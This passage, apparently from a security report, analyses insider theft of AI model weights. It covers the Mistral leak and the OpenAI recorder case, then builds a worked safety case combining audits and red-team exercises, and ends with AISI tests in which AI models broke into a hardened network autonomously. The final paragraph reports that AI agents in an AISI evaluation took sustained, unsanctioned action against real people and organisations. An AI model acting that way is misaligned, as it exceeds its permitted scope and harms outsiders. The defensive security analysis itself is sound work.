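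**Mistral.** RAND's count of leaked models includes one from the French company Mistral. In January 2024, a model appeared online that users thought performed suspiciously like one of Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Monitoring inside Mistral could not have stopped the leak, because Mistral had already given the customer a copy.

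No control caught the leak either. It came to light because the leaker posted the file where anyone could try it. If they had sold it privately, Mistral might never have known. Mensch added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to its source. A watermark may help a developer identify a leaker and deter others, but it can't recover the weights. The leaked copy was also compressed, which supports RAND's advice to plan for a thief who takes much less data than the original file contains.

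### The recorder at OpenAI

The OpenAI case has received the most attention and is the least settled. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security footage showed an engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, on several dates. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

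Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the complaint, adds that he allegedly entered the room on 5 October and seemed to look behind the television. That day, he also allegedly left a bag in another room, where OpenAI's security staff opened it and found a similar recorder. (Information Age credits the FBI with that search, but the summary of the complaint is probably more reliable.)

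The recorder that staff found two days after it was installed may not have been the first. Prosecutors later reported finding hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. If they are right, the recording went on for several weeks before anyone noticed, and the two-day figure makes detection look much faster than it was.

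Physical security allegedly failed because someone without permission could get into a room where executives discussed confidential plans. Prosecutors also allege that the engineer used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports allegations that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Any one question about a meeting room would look innocent, so monitoring would have had to connect many small events. Uploads to a personal account are easier to detect, but a photograph of a screen leaves no trace on the network. Model weights, however, would fill hundreds of millions of pages, too many to photograph.

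Prosecutors have charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, but not with stealing trade secrets or spying. A conviction on that charge would not establish that he took any technology or acted for a government. According to Bot Mutiny, his lawyer argued in a motion for release that prosecutors had found no new evidence for either theory, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. The judge released him on a $1 million bond in November. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

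OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is much less reassuring if the company's logs don't cover every copy of the weights and every route to them. OpenAI made the statement four days after the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating.

### Warnings from OpenAI's own staff

The arrest did not surprise some former employees. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's security. They said staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

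Staff complained mainly that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have given some protection, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Staff also worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack.

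OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". It said much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach. One said a senior executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, before the recorder came to light.

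The complaints and the reply are compatible. The employees were talking mostly about code and research, and a company could leave both widely visible while guarding its weights closely. But access to code still matters for the security of the weights, because someone who can read the code that handles them may learn where the copies are and which systems protect them. And an outsider who knows that one repository contains no weights still doesn't know whether there are copies in backups, on research clusters or on laptops.

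Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Former employees may have grievances, and their knowledge may be out of date. The company, which Reuters describes as planning a very large stock market flotation, has a strong incentive to appear secure. The warnings are more credible because five people described similar problems, but it isn't clear how many of them saw the problems first-hand or how recently. An independent test of who can reach the weights would be better evidence than further statements from either side.

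### Why the known cases are a biased sample

A theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and then somebody discloses it. The expected number of known cases of any kind is

known cases = thefts × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Suppose there were 50 thefts across the industry, 10 by careless thieves and 40 by careful ones. If companies detected 80 per cent of the careless thefts and 5 per cent of the careful ones, and half of the detected thefts became public, the public would hear of four careless thefts and one careful one. Careful thieves would have committed four-fifths of all the thefts but only one-fifth of the known ones, so a developer that designed its monitoring around the known cases would mostly be preparing for people who are easy to catch.

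There is no publicly known case of an employee stealing a frontier model's weights, but thefts could have happened without becoming public. If there had been three, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 51 per cent chance that none had.

Disclosure also depends on incentives. A company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, since a trial would expose its weaknesses and worry customers. It is more likely to sue when the employee joins a competitor that could use the files. Prosecutors give priority to cases that may involve a foreign government. All three criminal cases above involve foreign nationals, but that partly reflects which cases the authorities look for and publicise, so it can't show that foreign staff are more likely to steal.

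The sample is also biased against the controls. If a colleague refuses to approve a suspicious export of weights, the theft never happens and no court hears about it. Court cases mostly involve controls that failed, and they don't show how many attempts the same controls stopped. Three of the five cases in the table rest on allegations, so some may turn out not to be thefts.

Ding's conviction shows that an engineer at a well-defended company could take trade secrets, and the Mistral leak shows that a customer's employee could release a model, but neither case shows how often such incidents happen. Developers could help by publishing yearly counts of blocked attempts, confirmed thefts and investigations, including those that cleared the employee. A thief would learn very little from these counts about how the controls work.

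## Combining audits and exercises in one safety case

A safety case is a good way for a developer to decide what a year of audit results and a handful of simulated thefts show together, because the developer must state which subclaim each piece of evidence supports. In 2024 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities, and the same structure works for a claim about staff.

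### A claim narrow enough to test

Take the claim "one employee acting alone is unlikely to remove a usable copy of the weights undetected". The developer has to define almost every word of it before anyone can check it:

- "One employee acting alone" covers anybody with a staff account, including administrators and contractors. It excludes conspiracies, people with help from a foreign intelligence service, and the staff of cloud companies.
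- "A usable copy" is a tenth of the weight file, the planning figure that RAND recommends, for any version of the model.
- "Undetected" means that nobody at the company recognises the misuse before that much data has left.
- "Unlikely" means that fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds.
- The claim lasts for a year, or until something important changes.

The safety case should cover contractors because they can have the same access as employees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor. The essay doesn't describe the group copying the model's weights, but a safety case limited to employees would have left out the contractor's access.

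*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the strength of a claim from the confidence it deserves. A weaker claim, such as that fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds, can deserve more confidence than a very strong one. To show with 95% confidence, by exercises alone, that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a developer would need to catch about 3,000 attempts in a row.

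The argument then rests on five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every copy of the weights | An audit that compares it with storage bills, purchase records and network logs | One unlisted copy |
| Logging, alerts and the cap on outgoing data worked on every listed copy all year | An automated check of every settings change and every gap in the logs | A week with the alerts off |
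| Nobody can switch these controls off alone | A review of permissions, and a harmless attempt by an administrator | An administrator who succeeds |
| Staff recognise at least nine in ten attempts in time | Covert exercises with a stand-in file | A route that works again when the tester repeats it |
| Nothing important has changed since the tests | A record of changes to systems, staff and attackers' tools | A new storage system that no tester has tried |

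All five subclaims have to be true for the claim to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. In a safety case fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. With five subclaims, each requires about 99 per cent. A developer that is 90 per cent sure of each subclaim should be only 59 per cent sure of the claim if the doubts are independent.

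Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers will find such high confidence very hard to reach, and they found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence at all. They still think the attempt improves a safety case because it shows which doubts matter most, and that seems right for insider-threat controls too.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The following numbers are invented, to show how the two kinds of evidence compare. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a developer's monitoring catches either 90 per cent of attempts or only 40 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. Each new result changes the odds by a simple rule:

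new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if monitoring is good ÷ chance of this result if monitoring is poor)

The first result is a clean audit. A developer with good monitoring probably keeps its records in order, so suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of a clean audit. But many companies with poor monitoring also keep tidy records, so suppose their chance is 80 per cent. The odds that monitoring is good rise from 1 to 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, which takes the reviewer's probability from 50 to 54 per cent.

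Then testers attempt five thefts, and the defenders catch all five. The chance of catching all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, if monitoring is good, and 0.4⁵, or 1 per cent, if it is poor. This result multiplies the odds that monitoring is good by about 58 and raises the reviewer's belief that it is good to 99 per cent.

But if the five attempts were too alike to be independent, they may provide no more evidence than a single test, which multiplies the odds by only 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4).

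| Exercise result, after a clean audit | Belief that monitoring catches 90% |
|---|---|
| No exercises | 54% |
| Five catches that amount to one test | 73% |
| Five catches in five independent tests | 99% |
| Four catches and one miss, independent | 84% |
| Three catches and two misses, independent | 27% |

The exercises are stronger evidence than audits because good and poor monitoring would produce very different results. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two tests by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The red teams gained deep control of both organisations' networks, but one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion while the other noticed nothing. These were not insider tests, and detecting the first intrusion didn't keep the red team out. Still, both organisations could plausibly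 have passed the same audit.

An audit that finds serious exceptions is more informative than a clean one. With the same invented numbers, an audit has a 5 per cent chance of finding serious exceptions if monitoring is good and a 20 per cent chance if it is poor. Finding them therefore lowers the probability that monitoring is good from 50 to 20 per cent, whereas a clean result raises it by only four points.

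The 99 per cent figure assumes that monitoring catches either 90 per cent of attempts or 40 per cent. If the alternative were 70 per cent instead of 40, the same clean audit and five independent catches would raise belief in the 90 per cent rate to only 81 per cent. The figure is also a measure of confidence in the monitoring, not the chance of catching a thief. Even a reviewer who is sure that monitoring catches 90 per cent of attempts should expect one attempt in ten to succeed.

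### What exercises miss and audits can find

The comparison between audits and exercises is reversed for the inventory. Suppose there is an even chance that an unlisted server holds a copy of the weights. Testers who target the main store will get the same results whether or not that copy exists, so catching them five times doesn't change the odds. Testers who are told to look for stray copies provide a little more evidence. If each of five independent searches has a 10 per cent chance of finding a stray copy when one exists, five failures raise the probability that there is none from 50 to 63 per cent.

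Suppose an auditor compares the inventory with storage bills and purchase records, and that this check finds an unlisted copy 80 per cent of the time when one exists. If the check finds nothing, the probability that the inventory is complete rises from 50 to 83 per cent.

The auditor has to look for internal models as well as copies of the released one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that a company should track, including versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, models trained to misbehave for research, and more permissive versions for people working in cyber defence. Any of these could be as useful to a thief as the original. The essay praises Anthropic for publishing an inventory in its February 2026 risk report, but notes that it apparently groups variants under the name of the main model. That may be enough for the public, but an auditor would need a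 separate entry for each variant, because they may be on different machines with different controls.

Exercises also reveal little about the days when none are run. If the alerts were off for one week of the year, five exercises on random days would have a 91 per cent chance of missing that week. An automated check of the settings history should find the gap.

Combining the figures shows where more work would help. Suppose the developer is 99 per cent confident in its monitoring, 83 per cent confident in its inventory, and 95 per cent confident in each of the other three subclaims. Multiplying these gives about 70 per cent for the whole claim. Adding up the doubts instead, which Barrett and colleagues also tried, gives 67 per cent and doesn't assume that the doubts are independent. A sixth successful exercise would raise the 70 per cent to 71, while a second inventory check, as good as the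 first but using different records, would raise it to 81.

The developer could add a second argument, that two-person approval would block the theft even if nobody noticed it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for one claim might make high confidence easier to reach. But an unlisted copy probably has no approval rule either, so however good the second argument is, confidence in the claim can't rise above the 83 per cent for the inventory.

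### When the audit and the exercise disagree

If the audit is clean but a tester takes the stand-in file, the theft shows that the tester's route works, and a clean audit doesn't change that. The two results should therefore not be averaged into a conclusion that security is fairly good.

The developer should first find out whether the auditor and the tester examined the same systems. Perhaps the tester used a storage system outside the audit's scope, so the inventory is at fault. Perhaps the control ran as designed and an analyst dismissed the alert, so both results are correct and the weakness lies with the people. The auditor may also have sampled the wrong records. Or the organisers may have given the tester so much help that no real employee could have done the same. That would weaken the exercise's result, but only if the organisers recorded the help at the time.

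When a tester finds a way out, the developer should withdraw the claim for that route until it has repaired the weakness and the tester has failed on a second try. The developer should also search its old logs for anyone who used the route before the tester did. This step is easy to forget but may be the most urgent, because if a tester can find the route in a few weeks, someone else may have found it earlier.

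The opposite conflict is harder to judge. Suppose the auditor finds that the alerts were off for a week in June, but the defenders caught all five testers in other months. The exercises should count for more than the audit in judging how good monitoring is when it runs. With the invented numbers, five independent catches raise belief in the monitoring from 20 per cent after the bad audit to 94 per cent. But the subclaim that the alerts ran all year is still false, because catches in other months don't change what happened in June. The developer has to investigate that week separately, for example by checking whether the cap on outgoing data stayed on. If it did, too little data could have left in a week to matter. If nobody can tell, the developer should exclude the week from its claim and say so.

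People are good at explaining away results they dislike, so it helps to agree beforehand on which results would defeat the safety claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers set measurable thresholds for how well their safeguards must work, and commit to pausing development or deployment if they cannot meet them. For insider exercises, the threshold could be a single successful theft, which would suspend the claim until a repeat attempt fails.

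Someone outside the security team should then decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Barrett and colleagues recommend external challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. An outsider can ask why the developer discounted the one exercise that went badly, although the usual objection, that outsiders don't know the systems well enough, is partly true.

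### Who should see the results

A full exercise report describes a way to steal the weights, so the developer should guard it almost as closely as the weights themselves. Engineers need to see the weakness they are repairing. The executive responsible for security and the directors who oversee the work need all the results, including any unrepaired weaknesses. For executives with little technical background, Barrett and colleagues favour diagrams over text, which seems sensible as long as the diagrams still show the number of missed attempts.

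An independent reviewer also needs the whole record, including attempts that the organisers cancelled or excluded, because the reviewer can't check a summary without it. Reading the record on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law allows for audits, is a reasonable compromise.

Other developers could learn from the results without seeing the details. The more than 20 leaders and experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons as the second most important task in AI security. After fixing the problem, a developer might tell its competitors that its monitoring had missed backup systems, without saying which systems or how the tester reached them. CISA does something similar for the public. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes how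 the agency drew lessons for other organisations from its two red-team tests.

A public summary can safely include detailed test results. For example, a developer could state that between March and October, outside testers with staff accounts made 12 attempts across six scenarios to remove a stand-in file, and that controls blocked seven, staff detected three others in time, and two succeeded. The developer could add that it fixed both weaknesses and that the attempts failed when repeated. Readers also need to know which staff and models the claim covers, who ran the tests, whether an independent reviewer saw everything, and when the evidence expires. The summary should leave out where copies of the weights are kept, what triggers an alert, which route worked, and anything that would identify an employee.

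A dishonest employee who reads in the summary that two unnamed routes used to work learns very little about what works now. Developers may still object that two successes in 12 might encourage such an employee to try, and that concern is a good reason to publish the summary only after the repairs. Developers already describe some of their controls in public, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3.

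Publishing only good results would be worse than publishing nothing. A developer whose monitoring catches 40 per cent of attempts will rarely catch all three attempts in a round, but over ten rounds it has a 48 per cent chance of at least one perfect score to announce. It should therefore commit to publishing every round before it knows any of the results.

### When the evidence expires

Different changes make different evidence out of date. If the developer moves its weights to a new storage system, the old inventory and list of tested routes no longer apply, but the results on how quickly analysts respond to alerts may still hold. If the two best analysts leave, the inventory still applies, but the exercises tested a different team. Layoffs may make an attempt more likely even if every control stays the same, because more people have a grievance. A smaller model can also weaken the case,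 because a thief can copy it out sooner under the same cap on outgoing data.

A developer can reduce its confidence without discarding the old results. Suppose it replaces its alert software and thinks there is an even chance that the five successful exercises no longer apply. In the invented example, its confidence in the monitoring falls from 99 per cent to about 76, halfway back to the 54 per cent that the audit alone supported. New exercises can raise it again.

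This works only if somebody notices a change, so each piece of evidence should also have a fixed expiry date. A year seems a sensible limit for exercises, though any fixed number is partly arbitrary.

The evidence can also go out of date when nothing inside the company has changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that new attack methods may require new safeguards even if the model is the same. At the end of 2026, the most important such change is AI that could give an ordinary employee an expert hacker's skill.

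### Expert skill for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. AISI gave the network strong security controls and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. As of April, the best result on an easier network was three successes in ten attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview.

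Many safety cases probably assume, perhaps without stating it, that most staff couldn't reach the weights even if they wanted to. Suppose 100 of a developer's 3,000 staff have access to the weights, and 2 per cent of the other 2,900 could break into the systems that hold them. Then 158 people could steal the weights, but if AI gave everyone the skill to break in, all 3,000 could. The developer would have to monitor many more people, which would bring back the problem of false alarms, and its past exercises with unaided testers would provide little evidence of what staff could do with AI.

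*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the test network ran automated protection software but had no security team, and that neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can get past technical barriers, but almost no evidence about whether active defenders would catch it. Fifteen hours of probing would give a good security team many chances to notice the intrusion. In the worked safety case, the result casts most doubt on the subclaim that nobody can switch off the controls alone, and it leaves the detection rate unknown until somebody tests it again.

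AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect public use. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes versions without safeguards as common among frontier companies for use by staff, so an employee of an AI developer may have the kind of model that AISI tested. AISI found earlier in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, open-weight models with similar skill would be available between about March and June 2027. AISI warned that the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

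Some evidence suggests that good security still works. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says that in late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved a challenge in the top category. But after AISI's test, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Controls that don't depend on an attacker's lack of skill, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data, should keep most of their value.

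A jump in AI ability should therefore trigger new tests, just as a new storage system would. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it scaled up tests of its safeguards and security controls after early evaluations of an upcoming Astra model couldn't rule out the company's highest category of cyber risk. For insider threats, the natural test is to give a briefed employee the strongest model that staff can use, with defenders on duty as usual. This would include the active defence that AISI's network lacked.

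The developer would have to be careful with the model as well as the employee. During a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It would be safer for the model to look for a route on an isolated replica of the network, and for the employee then to try that route by hand on the live network.
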